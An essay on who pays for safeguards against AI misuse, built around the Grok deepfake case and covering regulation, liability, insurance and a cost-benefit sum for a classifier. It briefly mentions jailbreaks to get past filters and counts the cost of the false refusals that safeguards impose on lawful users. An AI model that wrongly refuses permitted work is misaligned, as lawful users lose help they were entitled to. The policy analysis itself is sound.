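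Prosecuting offenders depends on good reports from the company, and xAI's have been poor. xAI sends tips about AI-made abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such tips. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that, according to the center, more than 90 percent of xAI's tips lack the information needed to act on them.

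### What regulators and courts have done

None of the cases below had led to a fine at the date shown.

| Who acted | What they did in 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Opened a case against X on January 12 | Open on October 14, with no findings |
| European Commission | Opened a case against X on January 26 | Pending in early December |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Found in June that the deepfakes broke privacy law | Considers the company's changes insufficient |
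| Oregon and Virginia | Sued SpaceX, X and two related companies on November 23 | Unresolved in early December |

Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases could ask a court to block the site in Britain. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, but this problem was unrelated to Grok and X had fixed it. In September, Ofcom (2026) separately warned all platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

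The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them, as European law already required large platforms to do (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The duty to assess risk did little here because X decided what to assess.

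Canada's privacy commissioner thinks xAI's changes don't go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). A British MP, Jess Asato, has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Three teenagers in Tennessee are also suing xAI.

Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection law. Both say the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon adds that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Oregon's additional claim comes closer to a rule about design, because a company could avoid the claim about misleading people by promising less. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000, so the totals depend on what the courts count as one violation. SpaceX put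 its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

### Designing the images out

A developer can start by removing known abuse images from the training data. Child-protection organisations keep lists of these images' digital fingerprints, which let a developer find and delete copies without anyone having to look at them. Vergnolle notes accusations that xAI trained Grok on such material. Even after these images are deleted, a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult nudity may be able to produce abuse images, because image models can combine things they learned separately. To rule this out, the developer would have to remove adult nudity too, and would lose the artists and adult sites that want to generate it.

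Refusing all nudity when the model runs is simpler than trying to allow only the lawful kind. The filter has to recognise nudity, but not judge whether the person is real, adult or willing. Musk's rule for Grok, which permits some nudity of imaginary adults, requires judging whether the person is real and whether they are an adult on every image. However, a nudity filter alone would have missed much of the January surge, because many of the images showed people in minimal clothing.

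Blocking edits of real people deals with that gap. When a user uploads a photograph, or points to one in another person's post, the software can compare it with the edited version and refuse any change that exposes more of the body. This check is easier than deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous, because the evidence is in the two pictures. It will still frustrate some people with good reasons for such edits, such as a swimwear shop or someone editing their own holiday photographs.

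The software cannot tell whether the person in the picture is the user or has consented, and asking the user to tick a box confirming consent adds almost no protection. X also had an option that most image tools lack, which was to stop Grok from editing photographs in strangers' posts at all.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Companies normally test such filters by trying to defeat them, but with child abuse images the test may itself be a crime. American federal law treats a sexualised deepfake of a child as abuse material, and British law also covers computer-generated images. A tester breaks the law only if the filter fails and the model produces the illegal image.

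Testers can partly work around this by disconnecting the image generator and checking only whether the filter rejects the request, or by testing the same safeguards on images of adults. Neither method shows what the complete system would do.

In November 2025, a few weeks before the Grok surge, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise certain AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for abuse images without breaking the law. The change would remove an excuse for not testing and let outsiders check a company's claims. As proposed, though, it would permit testing but not require it. Even without it, xAI could lawfully have found out before launch that Grok would undress adults.

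Testing with adults has difficulties too. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports a test of ten "nudifier" websites, which undress people in uploaded photographs. The testers used a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid abusing a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began processing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. A site's operator could in principle reply that the picture didn't show a real person. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for tests that use real photographs donated for the purpose.

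### Bans on "nudification" tools

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers child abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, which may leave room for authorised testing. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

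Providers may not sell a tool made for this purpose. A general-purpose tool like Grok breaks the ban only if all of the following are true:

- such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce;
- users can get them without significant technical modification;
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them, and that correct misuse when people report it.

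The EU ban on AI nudification apps regulates the result and leaves the method to the maker, as Ekblom and Brown recommended for locks. It is much less specific than the immobiliser directive, which required 50,000 codes and resistance to ten days of guessing. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission invites comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

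The ban may also miss much of what Grok produced. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini doesn't obviously show her "intimate parts", so X's January block was, on paper, broader than the law.

Open-weight models are another difficult case. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German campaign group, argued in April that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text partly reflects this view. The ban seems not to cover the developer of a model that makes such images only after someone retrains it, though it does cover whoever offers the retrained version. It is less clear whether the ban covers a developer who publishes a capable model protected only by a separate filter, since a user can switch that off in minutes.

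The British government announced its own plan to ban nudification tools in December 2025 and confirmed it in January, after the Grok surge. Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* reports doubts about whether the ban would cover multi-purpose systems like Grok, which is why the European wording on general tools matters.

### A missing part, with substitutes on sale

In some ways, Grok's maker did what Hyundai and Kia did when they left out immobilisers. In both cases, misuse rose sharply once people learned how easy it was, and the fix came afterwards. X announced its block about two weeks after the surge began, which suggests that a safeguard was feasible, and it could surely have attempted one before launch. It is less well established whether rivals already had better protection. A complaint against xAI alleges that the company lacked "industry-standard guardrails", according to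 Vergnolle, but that is one side's account.

Grok's maker had worse incentives than the carmakers, who gained nothing when a thief took a Kia. Virginia alleges that SpaceX saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in weaker safeguards, and xAI marketed a "spicy mode". Musk praised X's growth in users during the surge. Many of the people in the photographs had never used Grok, so unlike car buyers, they could not protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

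The biggest difference from car theft is that someone Grok refuses can open a nudifier site, while a thief who can't start a Kia may have no other easy car nearby. Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the European ban began. The sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

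The block on Grok still has some value. Grok put the tool where the photographs and the audience already were, so a user could make an image on impulse and humiliate someone in front of their own followers. Using a separate site takes more effort, and some people will not bother. Nobody yet knows how many moved to one. Comparing traffic to the nudifier sites in the weeks before and after January 14 would help, since a jump would suggest displacement.

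The operators of the specialised sites have no interest in protecting anyone, so regulators have turned to the companies that send them users. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. Mantzarlis found that the sites also depend on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. Those companies can cut off a website, but they can't stop someone from running a downloaded model at home.

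## Who pays for safeguards in AI releases

Much of the harm from Grok's images fell on people who had never used it. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than a product's maker and buyer. Pollution is the usual example.

### Crime as pollution

A factory that dumps waste in a river leaves people downstream to deal with it. *Crime as pollution* (Farrell and Roman, 2006) applies the same reasoning to products that make crime easy. Crime can cost the public more than it costs the victim. Brown cites British estimates for 2003–04 that an average home burglary cost the victim £846 in stolen property and the criminal justice system £1,137.

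*Cost-Benefit Analysis for Crime Prevention*, an earlier essay by Roman and Farrell, argues that if a carmaker left out a security device but cut the price by enough to cover the extra risk of theft, the buyer would have no grounds for complaint. They suspect that few makers do this. Even a fair discount would compensate only the buyer, not a pedestrian hit by a joyrider in a stolen Kia. Likewise, an AI company cannot offer a discount to someone who never used its chatbot.

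Carmakers put locks in car doors without any law requiring them, because buyers wanted them. The market can supply safeguards this way when a product is a target of crime, because its owners want the protection. Makers of products used as tools for crime face much less pressure from customers, since most never notice the safeguard and a few would rather not have it.

Clarke and Newman found that most crime-proofed products are things like parking meters and shopping carts, which companies changed for commercial reasons. Makers have been most reluctant to act when they profit from the crime, when the fix is expensive or unproven, or when they are rushing to develop new products. The last condition applies to AI companies.

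Roman and Farrell suggested a "Pigouvian" tax, which charges a maker for the harm its product does to others until fixing the product becomes cheaper. They also suggested tradable permits, under which a phone maker would have an allowance of thefts for each model and could sell whatever it didn't use. Neither idea has got far. According to Ekblom, British interest in applying the "polluter pays" principle to crime led to significant changes in mobile phone services but then faded.

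### The objection that makers are not the criminals

Critics of this argument object to punishing a company for what somebody else chose to do. American carmakers made a similar objection in the 1960s and 1970s, when they blamed thefts on careless owners, according to research that Brown cites. Hyundai's lawyers have made a legal version of the objection.

A tax or a design rule is not really a punishment for the maker, and the thief is still prosecuted. Such measures make sense when the maker can prevent the crime much more cheaply than anyone else can. But Roman and Farrell think it is wrong to impose unreasonable costs on makers unless the gains are certain, and they warn that strict standards in one country could act as a trade barrier.

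AI adds two difficulties. The first is that a model's benefits also reach people who don't pay its maker, especially when the maker gives the model away. A developer that had to pay for all the harm from an open-weight model but earned nothing from its benefits would release fewer models than would be best for society.

It is also hard to decide how much harm a model adds when similar models are already available, as OpenAI argued was the case for gpt-oss. If every developer can subtract the harm that others' models would have done anyway, no developer pays for the harm that their models make possible together.

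### The ladder of government pressure

Brown sets out 13 steps a government can take to push makers to change a product, building on Clarke and Newman's list of the roles a government can play. The table groups the steps from least to most pressure and adds examples from cars, phones, banknotes and AI.

| Step | Earlier example | Nearest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Educating makers, then asking them politely | Central banks asking software firms to block banknotes | Voluntary safety pledges |
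| A confrontational request | The Home Secretary's meeting with carmakers in 1992 | The White House deadline for hiring auditors |
| Raising buyers' expectations, or working with insurers on discounts | Cheaper cover for secured cars | None yet on any scale |
| Naming and shaming | The Car Theft Index | Published government tests of Kimi K3 |
| Making security a selling point, or setting up a body to own the problem | Australia's theft reduction council | Britain's AI Security Institute |
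| Paying for research, or buying only secure products | British design research | UK AISI's work on data filtering |
| Tax breaks and subsidies | Western Australia's 30 dollars towards an immobiliser | A free classifier, so far only an idea |
| Legislation | The European immobiliser directive | The EU's AI Act and three American state laws |
| Lawsuits | The 2025 Hyundai and Kia settlement | State cases against OpenAI and SpaceX |

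Brown recommends starting with the gentlest measures. They are cheaper, and they change people's assumptions about who is responsible, which makes a later law easier to pass. Brown would legislate when crime costs the public more than the rule would, the makers refuse to act, and the public can't put enough pressure on them. Misuse of AI often meets the last condition because the victims aren't customers.

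In the United States, lawsuits are arriving before any federal law. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. The states borrowed a consumer-protection approach from New Mexico's case against Meta. Virginia and Oregon used the same kind of law against the companies behind Grok. The most forceful step probably came this early because attorneys general don't have to wait for Congress. Similarly, by 2005 more than 30 American cities and counties had sued the gun industry to recover the costs of gun violence.

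### What the law requires

Most American AI rules so far require companies to describe their precautions and report when something goes wrong, whereas an immobiliser rule requires carmakers to install a device.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025 | Disclosure, and for the riskiest models also testing and steps to reduce the risks |
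| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Adopted in 2024, with most duties due from December 2027 | Safeguards that protect digital products from attackers |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
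| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar disclosure, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audit rule. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

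None of the three state laws requires a particular safeguard, such as a classifier. Each company writes its own framework. Disclosure may still help, much as the Car Theft Index did, but people targeted by fraudsters don't choose which model the fraudsters use, so they gain nothing from comparing frameworks. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's bill, which lost safety and liability provisions before it became law.

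Europe's rules go further on paper. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them and reduce the dangers, whether or not the weights are open, but lets developers choose how. The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the immobiliser directive because it sets security requirements that products must meet before they go on sale, but it does little about customers who misuse them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing doubts about whether the AI Act's safeguards are sufficient and whether regulators have the resources to enforce them.

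According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three federal bills, MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE, would each create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to test models, whereas SAFE would have the government test them before a company used them internally or released them. The SAFE draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

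None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, a Senate draft would have overridden them in exchange for a federal duty of care and the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE's three sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

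The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. That could shift some of the cost of safety checks from government testers to the companies, although auditors have a reason to go easy on a company that pays them.

### Making developers liable

Laws can also change who pays for the damage without regulating the design. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would cover an AI agent that broke into a stranger's computer without being asked to, which Campedelli calls a crime by AI, but the draft would not clearly cover fraud committed with a convincing letter that the model wrote on request.

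Other proposals target misuse. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Europe proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses with Jahangir the resulting gaps and the case for trying again.

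These proposals differ mainly in whether a developer that took reasonable precautions still has to pay for harm, as it would under strict liability but not under a duty of care. Strict liability spares courts from deciding which safeguards are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. But Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Companies would presumably make that last move because, if they were liable for every use of their models, they would rather control the use themselves.

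The liability shift for American chip cards avoided most of these problems because it moved losses only to a bank or shop that had not adopted a specific, testable part. A similar rule for AI could make a hosted provider liable for certain harms only if it ran no classifier that met a published performance standard. Providers would know how to avoid liability, and there would be less to dispute in court. The rule would need a good standard, but no classifier yet reliably separates harmful requests about fraud or hacking from legitimate ones.

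Liability also does little to deter a company that could never pay. A small developer facing a claim for billions would go bankrupt, and a victim may have no practical way to sue a developer abroad.

### Insurance

Insurance can fix part of this problem, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to check its customers' precautions. But some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American business insurance, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. For years, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised, but that is a different risk from a criminal using software that works.

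Insurers learned which cars were easy to steal from decades of claims sorted by car model. They don't have comparable records linking crimes to AI models, and victims usually can't tell which AI model a criminal used, or whether the criminal used one at all. Without those records, an insurer has to guess at a premium or refuse cover, and can't offer a discount for a better safeguard.

Even with good data, the wrong people may pay. Kia owners paid higher premiums for a weakness they had not designed, and insurers are still trying to recover their losses from the manufacturers.

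### Who bears the costs now

Developers pay for the safeguards first. Filtering pretraining data adds little to the cost of training, but classifiers add a cost to every conversation. Paying customers, including those who would never ask about nerve agents, presumably cover part of that cost.

Safeguards also burden lawful users with false refusals, identity checks and delays, which don't appear in a company's accounts. These burdens fall mainly on specialists such as virologists, and on small security firms that are left out of Project Glasswing or have to accept OpenAI's liability terms.

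Small developers have trouble with the fixed costs, because writing a safety framework and hiring auditors costs roughly the same whether a model has ten thousand users or a hundred million. Open-weight developers avoid the running cost of classifiers, which passes to whichever company hosts the model.

Victims and taxpayers cover the rest of the cost. Taxpayers fund the police, the courts, and government testers such as UK AISI. Victims may get very little back even when regulators win, as with the small fund for owners in the Hyundai and Kia settlement.

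### The immobiliser sum, applied to a classifier

The Dutch study divided the price of an immobiliser by the number of thefts it prevented over a car's life. The same sum for a classifier is

cost per crime prevented = (extra computing + cost of false refusals) ÷ (crimes the model would otherwise enable × share prevented after displacement)

The first version of Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier is the best candidate for estimating who pays for safeguards because the company published two of the inputs. The classifier increased computing by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

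Calculating the top line requires two more numbers that are not public. If a conversation costs the provider 1 cent of computing and a false refusal costs the user $1 in lost time, the classifier costs $2,370 in computing and $3,800 in refusals per million conversations, a total of $6,170. The assumed cost of a refusal matters most, since the total is $2,750 at 10 cents per refusal and $40,370 at $10.

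Both numbers in the denominator are also missing, although the Dutch researchers had them for cars. Nobody has published how many serious crimes a chatbot without a classifier would enable, or how many of the people attempting them would give up when refused. We can still calculate what those numbers would have to be.

| Harm from one crime | Crimes the classifier must prevent, after displacement, to cover $6,170 per million conversations |
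|---|---|
| $200, close to an average British remote card fraud | 31 per million conversations |
| $5,500, the lowest Dutch estimate for a vehicle theft | 1.1 per million conversations |
| $1 billion | 1 per 162 billion conversations |

The first two rows only give a sense of scale, since a chemical weapons classifier doesn't stop fraud or car theft. A fraud classifier would have to meet the threshold in the first row, and it would probably cost more because so many honest letters look like dishonest ones.

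The $1 billion in the last row is a threshold from a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Preventing one $1 billion disaster per 162 billion conversations is a hard target. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, or 36.5 billion a year, the classifier would cost about $225 million a year at these prices. To justify that by preventing $1 billion disasters, it would have to cut the annual chance of one by more than 22 percentage points, which is implausible for one company's filter. For a $100 billion disaster, such as a serious epidemic, the required cut is about 0.2 points. Whether the first version paid for itself therefore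 depends almost entirely on very rare, very large events. The newer version needs less computing, and if the total cost fell by 90 percent, these thresholds would too.

The people behind such a disaster would also be the hardest to stop. Roman and Farrell expect opportunists to respond strongly to a small increase in risk and committed offenders to respond much less. Someone planning a chemical attack may spend days on a jailbreak or move to an open-weight model, so safeguards probably prevent a smaller share of the most harmful misuse than of other misuse.

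Counting only financial losses can also miss most of the harm. Roman and Farrell cite estimates that in 1993 crime in the United States caused about $150 billion a year in tangible costs, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $450 billion in pain, suffering and lost quality of life. A woman whose photograph Grok altered may have been harmed without losing any money.

Even so, the calculation is much easier for Grok because the misuse was common. Suppose that blocking edits of real people would have cost xAI $3 million, that only a tenth of the estimated 3 million sexualised images showed a real person who had not agreed, and that half of those images would have been made on another site anyway. The block would have prevented 150,000 abusive images in 11 days, at $20 each. Few people would value the harm of such an image at less than $20.

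Some of the missing inputs could be measured. A provider could apply a new fraud filter to a random half of its accounts and compare how many in each half later drew complaints or police requests. The European deadline allowed the Dutch researchers to make a similar comparison. A randomized experiment would be unethical for safeguards against nerve agents.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

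A common argument against regulation is that large companies can absorb the cost and smaller rivals can't. This was a minor concern for car security because an immobiliser costs at most about 50 euros a car. Brown even suggests that manufacturers may welcome a rule, because none of them then has to raise prices alone. The concern is more serious for AI because so much of the cost is fixed. Revenue thresholds like New York's address this by exempting smaller companies, but an exempt company could still publish a very capable open model.

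Companies' lobbying has fed the suspicion. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that the three leading American developers had not signed at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. A company without open models would gain from restrictions on them. That doesn't show that the restrictions are wrong, and Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone, has its own interest in opposing them.

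The lobbying over rules for the largest companies suggests that they have been more successful at weakening the rules that apply to them than at using rules to keep out competitors. California's bill lost provisions under industry pressure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies".

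### Does voluntary action fail?

In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition acknowledged that the companies' voluntary transparency commitments are progress but argued that they go only as far as the companies allow.

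The record on voluntary safeguards is more mixed than the letter suggests. Photoshop's banknote check was voluntary, and so were the immobilisers on most American cars. But Hyundai and Kia left them out, and thieves targeted their cars. Voluntary action tends to fail in this way, and the consequences are worse for AI because an unprotected model is easier to find than an unprotected car.

A law would deal with that only if it covered the least careful developers and took effect in time. Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. European carmakers had almost three years between the immobiliser directive and the date when it covered every new car. Delay matters more for AI, because an open-weight model published before the law took effect would still be available afterwards.
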